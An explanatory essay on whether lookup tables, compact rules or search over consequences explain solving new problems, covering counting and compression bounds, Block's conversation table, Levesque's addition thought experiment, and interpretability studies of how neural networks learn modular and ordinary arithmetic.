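# Can new problems be solved from stored answers? Counting and compression arguments, and the case for reusable rules

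## Stored answers, rules and search: the argument in steps

A system can solve a problem by recalling a stored answer, by following a fixed procedure, or by predicting the outcomes of several options and choosing the best. For all but the smallest families of problems, the possible cases far outnumber the answers a physical memory can hold. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude that any system that solves new and hard problems must be comparing the outcomes of different choices. Others reply that problems have regularities, so a few reusable rules can cover an enormous number of cases without any comparison of outcomes.

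A *state* is a complete description of the situation in which a system has to choose an action. A *policy* is anything that gives an action for each state, however it works inside. *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook on systems that learn from rewards, allows a policy to be a simple function, a lookup table or a long computation such as a search. So an observer can't tell how a system reaches its choices just from knowing that its policy is excellent.

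### Three ways to sort a list

Suppose someone shuffles 20 cards, each with a different name on it, and wants them back in alphabetical order.

A *lookup table* is a policy that stores a separate answer for every input. Twenty cards can lie in 20! = 20 × 19 × … × 1 orders, about 2.4 × 10^18. The answer for each order is a different set of instructions (take the seventh card first, then the fifteenth, and so on). Even in the shortest possible encoding, each answer takes about 61 bits, so the answers alone would fill about 19 million terabytes.

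*Search over consequences* means generating several possible actions or plans, predicting where each leads, and choosing by the predicted results. A sorting program that works this way goes through the possible rearrangements, works out the list each would produce, and stops at the first list that is in order. The program takes only a few lines to write, but it may need all 2.4 × 10^18 trials, which would take 77 years at a billion trials a second.

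A *rule* is a compact procedure that computes an answer from features of the input without comparing the outcomes of alternatives. Insertion sort, for example, is roughly what people do with a hand of playing cards. It picks up the cards one at a time and slides each to the left past every card that belongs after it. The second card needs at most one comparison, the third at most two, and the twentieth at most 19. Sorting 20 cards therefore takes at most 190 comparisons, and the program is again a few lines long.

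When the program slides a card past its neighbours, it compares names, which are features of the input. It never compares two finished arrangements to see which is better. If this still seems like trying out places, the program can sort by counting instead. For each card, it counts the names that come earlier in the alphabet, so a card with six earlier names goes in seventh place. This takes one comparison for each pair of cards, 190 in all, and tries no places.

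The short rules work because alphabetical order is consistent. If Adams comes before Baker and Baker before Clark, then Adams comes before Clark. A couple of hundred facts about pairs are therefore enough to determine which of the 2.4 × 10^18 orders is correct. *Structure* means regularities like this, which let one short procedure cover many problems. If somebody had chosen each shuffle's answer by tossing coins, there would be no structure to exploit, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the table would reproduce the answers.

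*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, has an even smaller example. A robot vacuum cleaner moves between two squares and senses only which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so it has four possible inputs. A table with an action for every history of up to ten inputs has about 1.4 million entries. Three lines can replace the table: if the square is dirty, clean it; otherwise, if on the left, go right; otherwise, go left. Nearly all of the saving comes from ignoring the history, which makes no difference to what the robot should do.

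### From counting to search

The argument that leads from the size of the table to search over consequences has five steps.

1. Possible problems outnumber the answers that any machine can store.
2. So a system cannot have stored most of the answers in advance.
3. So a system that solves problems it has never met computes its answers.
4. Computing an answer means going through possibilities.
5. Going through possibilities means weighing their outcomes.

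The first three steps are well supported. For a system that can receive |P| different inputs at each moment and runs for T moments, *Intelligent Agents* puts the size of the table at |P| + |P|² + … + |P|^T entries. Even chess, which Russell and Norvig call a tiny and well-behaved fragment of the real world, needs at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. No designer would have time to fill in such a table, and no learner would meet enough cases to fill it in from experience. Even if the table were a manageable size, its designer would have no guidance on what to write in it. Sutton and Barto conclude in *Optimality and Approximation*, a section of their book, that when there are more states than a table can have entries, a more compact function has to replace the table.

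A blog post, *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, uses the count to test whether a closed box contains a lookup table. The *description length* of a program or table is the number of bits needed to write it down. A program that computes a function stays the same length however many inputs are tried, whereas a table grows with every entry. Compression slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Under the best possible code, a string that fills m of a table's M cells takes log₂(M/m) bits each time it appears. If a tester tries N inputs, and all the inputs and outputs differ, each string fills one of 2N cells, so the table needs at least 2N × log₂(2N) bits. If the program in the box is a million bits long, about 31,400 correct answers are therefore enough to show that it is not a table.

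The test has limits. A table may be enough for a system that only ever receives a few inputs, and it can even be shorter than the program it replaces. Many programs are also part table and part rule. For example, a program can square the last digit of any whole number by computing the remainder on division by ten and looking up its square among ten stored values. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* counts this as computing the function, since the remainder captures something true of every input. One commenter on the post argued that, for most practical purposes, computing a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. The post's author replied that it still matters how a program generates its outputs, because a table and a direct computation that agree on one set of inputs may behave differently on others.

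More important, the length test excludes only a table. Another commenter brought up a program that can check an answer but has no method for finding one, so it tries every candidate in turn. This program and insertion sort are both short, so length can't be used to distinguish them, even though only the first one searches.

Sorting therefore satisfies steps one to three but not step four. Computing square roots is another such case. Russell and Norvig recall that engineers and schoolchildren used large printed tables of square roots until the 1970s, when a five-line program for Newton's method replaced the tables. Newton's method starts from a guess, divides the number by it, and averages the guess and the result to get the next guess. Each guess determines the next, so the program has no alternatives to choose between.

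A defender of the argument can answer that sorting and square roots are unusually structured, and that hard problems have much less structure. That may well be right. When Ngo and Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, debated related questions in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that an effective book of regulations would need a "physically unmanageable" number of rules. But this is a claim about how many rules a task needs, which the number of possible inputs does not settle. Planning researchers argued in 1989 about this difference between the number of possible inputs and the number of rules needed.

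Step five has a separate weakness, because a program can go through many possibilities without weighing any outcomes. One that scans a table for the row matching its input does this. For search over consequences, the possibilities have to be actions or plans, and the system needs some way of predicting where they lead. *Intelligent Agents* illustrates the difference with two automated drivers that look the same to a bystander. One has a rule to brake when the brake lights ahead come on. The other is designed to answer "What will happen if I do such-and-such?" It predicts that the car in front will slow down, and brakes because no other action avoids a collision.

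Search does make it easier to adapt to changed conditions. When it starts to rain, the driver that predicts outcomes can revise one belief, about how well its brakes work, and all its behaviour adjusts, while the driver with rules needs many of them rewritten. So the ability to search may be worth having even where a rule exists, though this doesn't show that every solver must search.

People use the word "search" loosely. *Searching for Search*, an essay on what to look for inside neural networks, concedes that "we don't even know what 'search' is". Some writers apply the word to any process that takes in a goal and returns a plan, however it does so. Step five is a substantial claim only under the narrower definition, which involves predicting outcomes. That definition also agrees with a division from operations research. In *Policy function approximations (PFAs)*, Warren Powell sorts policies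 into four classes. Only one class, which includes lookup tables and neural networks that map a state directly to a decision, does not involve solving an optimisation problem.

AI researchers care about the argument because it bears on how capable systems choose actions. If solving hard new problems requires search over consequences, systems that solve them will choose actions by their results, including results nobody asked for. If reusable rules are enough, solving such problems is weaker evidence that a system chooses actions by their results.

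### When the search takes place

*Design time* is when a system is built or trained, and *run time* is when it is given a problem. Suppose an engineer has a computer search through millions of fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps, testing each one, and keep one that sorts every list of 20 cards. That sequence then sorts a shuffled list by following its fixed steps, without trying alternatives or judging results. This is *amortised search*, a search at design time whose results are compressed into a policy that does not search at run time.

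A defender of the five-step argument can always fall back on amortised search and say that the search must have happened earlier. That is true of many systems, but the conclusion is then about where a system's policy came from rather than what the system does with a new problem. A policy produced by an earlier search may be unable to predict outcomes now, and it may keep producing the same actions after they have stopped working.

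### Three senses of "new"

The argument is about new problems, and people mean at least three things by the word.

In the weakest sense, a problem is new if it is an *unseen input*. Supervised learning trains a system on labelled examples, and Sutton and Barto describe its aim as acting correctly "in situations not present in the training set". Nearly every thorough shuffle of 20 cards is new in this sense, and insertion sort still sorts it correctly.

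A problem can also be an *unseen combination of familiar parts*. A driver may have braked behind other cars, slowed down in rain and given way at junctions, but never done all three at once. Simple rules that each cover part of a problem, and together handle new combinations, are called *compositional heuristics*. They can fail, for example when the rule for the car ahead requires hard braking but the rule for wet roads requires gentle braking. Something then has to settle the conflict. How often familiar rules combine without such trouble depends on the task and has to be found by observation.

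Finally, some problems have *unfamiliar parts*. Russell and Norvig call an environment unknown when the system, or its designer, does not know what its actions do. Their example is a new video game, where the screen may show everything but the player still has to press the buttons to learn what they do. Old rules may be of little use here. Searching over consequences is also difficult until the player has learned enough to predict where each action leads.

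The first step of the argument is a count of unseen inputs. The conclusion is most interesting when it is about unfamiliar parts, but the argument gives no reason why what holds for unseen inputs should also hold for unfamiliar parts.

### Four questions for any case

Whether a particular success on new problems is evidence of search depends on the answers to four questions.

1. *How large would a table be?* Counting the possible inputs usually settles this, at least roughly. If the table would fit in the system's memory, the argument does not get started.
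2. *Does a short rule exist?* A working program proves that one does. Failure to find one proves little, so a negative answer needs a mathematical argument.
3. *Does that rule weigh outcomes?* For a program that people wrote, one can read the code. For a trained neural network, researchers have to experiment on its internal workings, and the results can be open to more than one reading.
4. *What does it cost?* A short procedure may take longer than anyone can wait, and a fast one may have needed an enormous search at design time or may give wrong answers in some proportion of cases.

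## Conversation: a machine that stores every reply

The best-known lookup table in philosophy is an imaginary one that can hold a conversation. Ned Block described it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) as an objection to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think.

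### Block's tree of conversations

Block's test lasts an hour. A typist can type only a limited amount in that time, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a large and clever team of programmers who list every conversation in which everything one party says is sensible. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers pretend to be a specific person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

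When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, chooses one at random, and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

Block also describes a more compact version that replaces the list with a tree. The first branches are all the sentences the judge might open with. The programmers attach one reply to each, then add a branch for everything the judge might type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine follows the branch that matches the judge's words and types the reply stored there. Each reply is written for one particular conversation history, so the machine can refer back to a remark from ten minutes earlier without a separate memory for topics or names.

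Block argued against the view that a capacity to respond sensibly, whatever anyone says, is enough for intelligence. His machine has that capacity, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. His argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, which was his main answer to the objection that it would be too big to exist. He thought the evidence from psychology was overwhelmingly against the theory that people talk by using stored replies.

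Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already sketched this idea in their 1956 preface to *Automata Studies*. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes their remark that a machine could in principle hold a ready-made response, chosen arbitrarily, for every input it might receive. They thought such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without fitting our ordinary concept of it.

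René Descartes had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion in part five of his *Discourse on Method* (1637). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he was confident that no machine could reply meaningfully to everything people might say to it. He held that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action, while reason can be used on every occasion. He concluded that, in practice, no machine could have enough parts for everything that happens in life.

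Descartes was right that giving a machine a separate part for every occasion is hopeless. But he assumed that a machine has no alternative, and insertion sort is a counterexample because it applies the same few rules to every list. He also used the shortage of parts to draw a conclusion about reason in general, not about how outcomes compare.

### Counting the conversations

A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 20,000^1,000 strings of 1,000 words, or about 10^4301. The observable universe contains fewer than 10^80 atoms. But nearly all of the strings are gibberish, so a fairer count includes only conversations that make sense.

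Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them are also meaningful. A thousand words make 50 such sentences, which gives (10^15)^50 = 10^750 conversations. Another estimate uses the predictability of English. Shieber's calculations allow five bits of information per word, so 1,000 words carry 5,000 bits, and there are about 2^5,000, or 10^1505, typical texts of that length. Counting only sensible conversations cuts the exponent by well over half but still leaves far too many to store.

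The tree needs fewer entries than the list because it holds only one reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge types half the sentences and always makes sense, the last level of the tree has (10^15)^25 = 10^375 replies. But the judge can also type nonsense, and Aunt Bertha would have to react to it. If the judge's 500 words can be any words, the number goes back up to about 10^2150.

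*The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (Omohundro, 2014) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the visible universe can store 10^92 bits. At five bits a word, a 20-word reply takes 100 bits. Even if the judge chooses each remark from only 10^15 meaningful sentences, storing a reply to every possible sequence of six remarks would take all 10^92 bits.

A smaller vocabulary doesn't help much. Block suggests Basic English, a simplified English with 850 words, but this still allows about 10^2929 strings of 1,000 words. The tree grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, because each further exchange multiplies its size by the number of things the judge might type.

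Block also suggested combining a few small trees with tricks from ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for key words and ranked them. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it used one of its replies about fathers, because "father" ranked above "everybody". A version of about 200 lines could fool people in short conversations, though rarely for long once they set out to test it. Block conceded that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size, but he thought they might postpone it long enough to imitate an ordinary, easily bored person.

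The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts this. If a judge types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name, a pure tree needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might have given. A program that stores the name in memory and retrieves it later needs only one set. This makes the tree much smaller, but it does so by replacing part of the table with a rule. McDermott argues that nobody has shown how to shrink the tree far enough without solving the hard problems of language and knowledge that the table was supposed to avoid.

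### The longest test a table could pass

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns the count into a length of time. If conversation carries β bits per second, there are about 2^(βt) typical conversations lasting t seconds. A store of radius r holds αr³ bits, where α depends on how densely it packs them. Even if each conversation takes up only a single bit, the longest test the machine can pass is

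t = log₂(αr³) / β.

Shieber assumes a speaking rate of 200 words a minute, which makes β about 16.7 bits per second. For α he assumes one bit in every Planck volume, a cube roughly 10^−35 metres across, and calls this a gross overestimate. A store the size of the universe could then support a test of 36.6 seconds, or about 120 words. Because the length of the test grows with the logarithm of the store's volume, a store with ten times the radius would add only 0.6 seconds.

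A store that large would also be useless, because a signal could not cross it before the test ended. When Shieber allows time for one question to reach the far edge of the store and the answer to return, the best radius is 13.5 light-seconds and the longest test is 26.9 seconds. With a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre and a radius of one mile, the longest test is 5.6 seconds, enough for about 19 words.

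Shieber agrees with Block that the machine is logically possible. But he argues that a judge in the actual world can rule out a complete table of replies once a machine has talked sensibly for several minutes. The limit on how long a conversation such a table could cover is hard to dispute, because changing the assumed storage capacity by a factor of a million moves it by only about a second.

A table might still cover only the conversations that judges are likely to start. Shieber's 2007 paper addresses this by treating the judge's questions as a random sample. If a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible inputs, the chance that it gets more than three quarters of a random sample right is at most about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Real judges don't choose at random, and many open with "How are you?", so a modest table could do well for an exchange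 or two, but after that nearly every conversation is one that nobody has had before.

### Who worked out the replies

Block argues that the intelligence belongs to the programmers. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he can play chess.

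Block does not say this of every machine that people design. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its answers would be its own, because nobody would have worked them out beforehand. With the table, the programmers have to work out every answer in advance, which is vastly more work than answering as the conversation goes along. In a 1,000-word conversation, a person has to think of 25 replies, while the programmers have to think of about 10^375, nearly all for conversations that will never take place.

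McDermott objects to having people fill in the table. If actors improvised Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, the judge would be talking to the actors. The same would be true if they recorded replies to everything the judge might type next, or worked two or three exchanges ahead. McDermott sees no point at which recording further ahead would produce a machine that is a fair candidate for the test.

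He proposes that the table could come from a program instead. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk for an hour. It reads a message, updates its stored knowledge, replies, and waits for the next message. An automatic process could replace this general procedure with a separate instruction for each possible message, computing the reply and the updated knowledge in advance. It could then do the same for every possible second message, and so on to the end of the hour. The result would be Block's table, a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed these messages, print this reply".

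Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, make small changes of this kind to gain speed. Each change preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott asks at what point the program would lose its intelligence. He concludes that the whole table may be an optimised version of an intelligent program, with whatever mental states the original had. He thinks people miss this because they compare a person with the simple lookup procedure instead of considering the entire table.

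The argument assumes that a program could model a mind in this way, as McDermott acknowledges. Even if so, a defender of Block can answer that the changes preserve the replies but not the process that produces them, and Block's point was that the process matters. Intelligence could also disappear gradually, without a sharp boundary. Block says in a note that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary.

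The table does not search over consequences at run time, whoever is right about mental states. If the original program chose its replies by predicting how the judge would react, the process made all those predictions while filling in the table. If the original program followed rules, the process applied them at that stage too. Two programs that give the same replies would produce identical tables, so no one could tell from even a complete copy of the table whether its answers had come from search.

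### Chomsky and unlimited sentences

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar argument about what speakers know. People constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them, and there is no longest sentence, since a speaker can always add another clause. Any stock of stored sentences or learned responses is finite, so knowing a language cannot consist of having one.

No actual person understands a sentence of a billion words. Block reports that Chomsky attributes this limit to distraction, boredom, shortage of memory and, eventually, death, not to the mechanisms for understanding language. Block considers the objection that people could continue a conversation indefinitely if they didn't have those limits, whereas his machine would run out of replies. He accepts that this is probably true, but points out that it is a claim about internal mechanisms, which someone who defines intelligence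 purely by behaviour is not entitled to make.

The argument also holds if the number of possible sentences is finite. A person who heard one sentence every second for a century would hear about 3 × 10^9 sentences, while Miller estimated that there are 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences. Almost any 20-word sentence would therefore be new to that person.

Chomsky inferred that speakers have a *grammar*, a finite set of rules for combining words and phrases. A very small one has three rules:

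1. A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
2. A noun phrase is "the" and a noun, with or without "that" and a verb phrase after it.
3. A verb phrase is a verb followed by a noun phrase.

These rules produce "the dog chased the cat" and "the dog chased the cat that ate the fish". Rule 2 can use rule 3, and rule 3 always uses rule 2, so a sentence can keep growing. Even if extra clauses are added only at the end, a vocabulary of ten nouns and ten verbs gives 10^21 sentences that contain ten verbs each.

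Using this grammar doesn't require predicting the outcomes of actions. A program can build a sentence by applying the rules in turn. A program that analyses sentences may have to compare several groupings of the same words, as in "I saw the man with the telescope", which has two readings, but these are all descriptions of a sentence it already has. For grammars of this type, standard methods find an analysis in time that grows no faster than the cube of the sentence's length.

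However, a grammar does less than Block's machine. It determines which sentences are well formed, but most well-formed sentences would be absurd replies to any given remark. Speakers might choose a sensible reply by further rules, by predicting how the listener will react, or by a mixture of the two, and Chomsky's argument does not show which. Language models show that some compact procedure for choosing replies exists, since they hold long conversations with a tiny fraction of the storage a table would need.

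## Addition: rules too small to be a table

Schoolchildren learn a complete set of rules for addition, so it is easy to compare the size of those rules with the size of the table they replace. The comparison is harder for a language model because nobody has written down the rules by which it produces a sensible reply.

There are 10^20 pairs of numbers with up to ten digits each. Every sum is below 2 × 10^10 and fits in 35 bits, so a table of all the sums would take about 440 exabytes, or 440 million terabytes. This counts only the answers and assumes the machine can work out the right row from the two numbers.

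Column addition needs 200 stored facts, one for each pair of digits with a carry of 0 or 1. For example, 8 + 5 with a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a new carry of 1. Each result fits in five bits, so the 200 facts take 1,000 bits, less than the text of this paragraph. The rest of the method is a loop that starts at the right, looks up the fact for each column, writes down the digit, and takes the carry to the next column. To add 4,786 and 1,259, the loop writes 5, 4, 0 and 6 from right to left, giving 6,045.

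The method works because the columns to the right affect a column only through the carry, which is a single bit. When the numbers grow from ten digits to twenty, the table grows from 10^20 rows to 10^40, while column addition uses the same 200 facts and takes ten more steps. At each step, exactly one fact matches the column, so there are no alternatives to compare.

### Levesque's Summation Room

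The computer scientist Hector Levesque used addition to answer a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a book that tells him which characters to write in reply to Chinese messages. People outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands nothing. Searle answered the objection that the man and the book together understand Chinese by saying that the man could memorise the book and still not understand a word. Levesque thought that whether the man would then understand Chinese depends on what is in the book.

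Levesque replaced the Chinese messages with lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the man with a person who can't add. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on, twenty levels deep. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on until they reach a page with the total. Levesque agrees that this person is not adding, but Book A would need 10^200 entries. He assumes the universe has 10^100 atoms, far more than the usual estimate, and even then each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries. A partial book with 10^20 of the answers would have only a 1 in 10^180 chance of covering a random list.

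Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 table of digit sums and four short procedures. The first looks up the sum of two digits, the second adds a digit to a running total, the third works down a column of twenty digits, and the fourth adds the columns from right to left, carrying as it goes. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if nobody has told them that the marks on the page are numbers.

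Levesque also considers books with larger tables. Book D handles two columns at a time with a 100 × 100 table. Book C comes with a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, which he put at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. He counts both as addition, because Book D adds in base 100 and Book C in base 10^10. In binary, a 2 × 2 table would be enough. To him, the important difference is that a small change would let any of these books handle longer lists and longer numbers, whereas Book A has a fixed number of pages. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, someone could memorise the device's answers and still not know how to add.

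Levesque concludes that once a task is too big for a table, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. He would call any such procedure addition, however strange it looked. He compares it to a multiplication method discovered in 1962, which needs about n^1.58 steps for n-digit numbers instead of n². That method looks nothing like the one taught in school, but it is still multiplication. He then argues that unrestricted conversation in Chinese is far more complex than answering a 200-digit message with 12 digits, so it must be even harder to fake.

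The case against Book A is convincing because it relies only on counting. The claim that every workable alternative is real addition depends partly on how broadly Levesque uses the word "addition". Searle could also accept that a reader of Book B can add, while denying that the reader understands what numbers are. But Levesque's books do show that little follows about search from the case against Book A. With Books B, C and D, a reader can compute totals that the books don't store by looking up smaller sums in a fixed order.

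### The smallest possible table

A table can use codes to take up less space. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* works out how much space codes can save, which is where the formula 2n × log₂(2n) comes from.

Suppose a tester has received n correct answers. A table that contains them has 2n cells, n for inputs and n for outputs. The program can replace each distinct string with a short codeword. If string i appears in mᵢ cells and its codeword is lᵢ bits long, the table takes up

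L = Σ mᵢ lᵢ bits.

The codewords can't all be short. For the program to tell where each one ends without separators, their lengths must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. This works like a budget of 1, in which a one-bit codeword costs a half and a three-bit codeword costs an eighth. The cheapest way to spend the budget is to give the most common strings the shortest codewords. Minimising L under this limit gives

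lᵢ = log₂(2n / mᵢ).

The smallest table therefore has Σ mᵢ log₂(2n / mᵢ) bits. This is 2n times the *entropy* of the entries, the average number of bits per cell under the best code. If all the strings differ, every mᵢ is 1, so the entropy is log₂(2n) and the table takes 2n × log₂(2n) bits.

Suppose four different inputs all have the same output. The output fills four of the table's eight cells, so it gets a one-bit codeword, and each input gets a three-bit one. The table takes 4 + 12 = 16 bits. If all eight strings were different, it would take 24 bits.

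The million-bit program in the post's example adds a thousand zeros to the end of any string. Setting 2n × log₂(2n) equal to 1,000,000 gives the figure of about 31,400 queries for this program. Smaller programs need fewer queries. If a program for column addition took 10,000 bits, about 500 correct sums would be enough. A real table would be larger than the bound because the bound leaves out the code for decoding entries and finding the right row.

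### Hashing, repeated answers and hybrids

Repeated outputs weaken the test. If the tester asks only yes-or-no questions and the answers are evenly split, it takes about 53,500 queries to rule out a million-bit table, instead of 31,400. The post therefore advises testers to choose inputs with varied outputs.

One commenter raised *hashing*, in which a program uses a fixed calculation to turn each input into a row number, so it doesn't have to store the inputs. The commenter suggested that the number of distinct outputs would give a more robust bound, and the author agreed. If only the outputs take up space, and they all differ, the million-bit example needs about 62,700 queries.

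Hashing can also send many inputs to the same row. A program for adding two ten-digit numbers could keep one row for each possible total, about 2 × 10^10 rows, and send every pair to the row with the right total. But to find that row, the program would have to add the two numbers, so the table would save no work.

Column addition is part table and part rule, since it looks up 200 facts inside a loop. The post's author argued that any such hybrid smaller than the bound must have a part that captures a non-trivial fact about the function. In column addition, that part is the loop, which captures how carrying works.

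The author also argued that a program that tries every candidate must already have calculated the right answer before it can test them. This is true of addition, since the obvious way to check a proposed total is to add the numbers, but it isn't true of every problem. Trying candidates is useful only when an answer is easier to check than to find.

Even when the bound rules out a table, the program might compute a different function that agrees with addition on every input tested. The test is also of little use for very large programs. Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, has about eight billion parameters, the numbers set during training. At 16 bits each, they hold about 128 billion bits. There are 501,501 additions of whole numbers with a total of 1,000 or less, and by the formula a complete table of them could take as little as 15 million bits. The model has room for thousands of such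 tables, so correct answers to small sums don't show that it calculates them, and researchers have had to examine its internal workings.

### A network that stopped memorising

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of neural network behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The network had roughly 226,000 parameters, enough to memorise every training pair.

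It soon memorised the training pairs, getting every one right but doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned:

1. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
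2. It combines the two angles using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
4. It adds up these scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

When k is 1, this amounts to turning a clock hand by a places and then by b more. With a single value of k, the second-best answer would score 99.8% as much as the correct one. With five values, the waves all peak together only at the correct answer, so its score is clearly higher than the others.

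To check this account, the researchers changed parts of the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's errors much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies reduced its *loss*, a measure of error, by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which did not change its accuracy.

The new method had developed well before test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues describe three phases. The network memorised answers up to pass 1,400, formed the trigonometric method up to pass 9,400, and lost the memorised answers in a clean-up phase up to pass 14,000. The clean-up depended on weight decay, a training rule that keeps pushing parameters towards zero. Without weight decay or something similar, test accuracy never jumped. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also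 describes the process as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

Evidence from filtered outputs needs care, because the filter itself can do the generalising. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) tests a pure lookup table on the same task. The table stores 3,830 training answers and outputs zeros for the other 8,939 pairs, so its accuracy on those is about 0.9%, no better than guessing. When the researchers filtered its outputs by averaging over all pairs with the same sum, accuracy rose to 100%, because every possible sum had at least one stored answer. Nanda and colleagues used a related filter to track the method's early growth, so that part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. The finished network needed no filter to succeed on unseen pairs, so that result is unaffected.

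Other networks have since learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines multiplication modulo a prime, which had seemed to need a much messier method. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. The network had learned to do this, and researchers had missed it because their mathematical tools were suited to addition. According to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), McCracken and colleagues found in 2025 that several kinds of network approximate a Chinese remainder computation, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

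### Many small rules in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do it. Most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B, which reads each number from 0 to 1,000 as a single unit of text, or token. The researchers gave it short prompts such as "226 – 68 =".

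They first used *activation patching* to find which parts of the model affect its answer. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the output of a single part with that part's output on a different prompt, and measured how much the answer changed. The parts they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance on prompts it had answered correctly. Within those parts, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, accounted for most of this performance.

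Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. Several neurons together can determine the answer, though no single one does. For 226 − 68, for example, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 and another for results ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron for a third pattern could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues, who call this a "bag of heuristics", matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

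They tested this by switching off all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. If several patterns support each answer, that would explain the remaining accuracy. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage. Another method replaced memorisation in the modular network, but they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

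Llama3-8B still gets some of these small sums wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected that too few patterns might apply to them. Together, the neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less on the prompts it got wrong, either because some failed to respond when they should have or because their effects were too small.

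These are compositional heuristics, and they can fail in the way one would expect. But people chose the categories of pattern, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, and different categories might have revealed a more unified method. They also warn that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more unified method. It proposes that three language models represent each number as a point on a helix, a coil that records the number's size and its position in repeating cycles. To add, the model combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b, much as the modular network combined angles. In GPT-J, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the new helix, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 read the answer from it. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters describes the model's internal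 state better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

Both studies include GPT-J, so at least for that model they must be describing much the same mechanism. A neuron that reads one cycle of a helix would respond to even numbers, for example, or to numbers with a particular last digit, as a heuristic neuron does. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that such periodic features are only part of the mechanism. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for separate digit positions, confirms their role by intervening on them, and says that a unified account is still missing.

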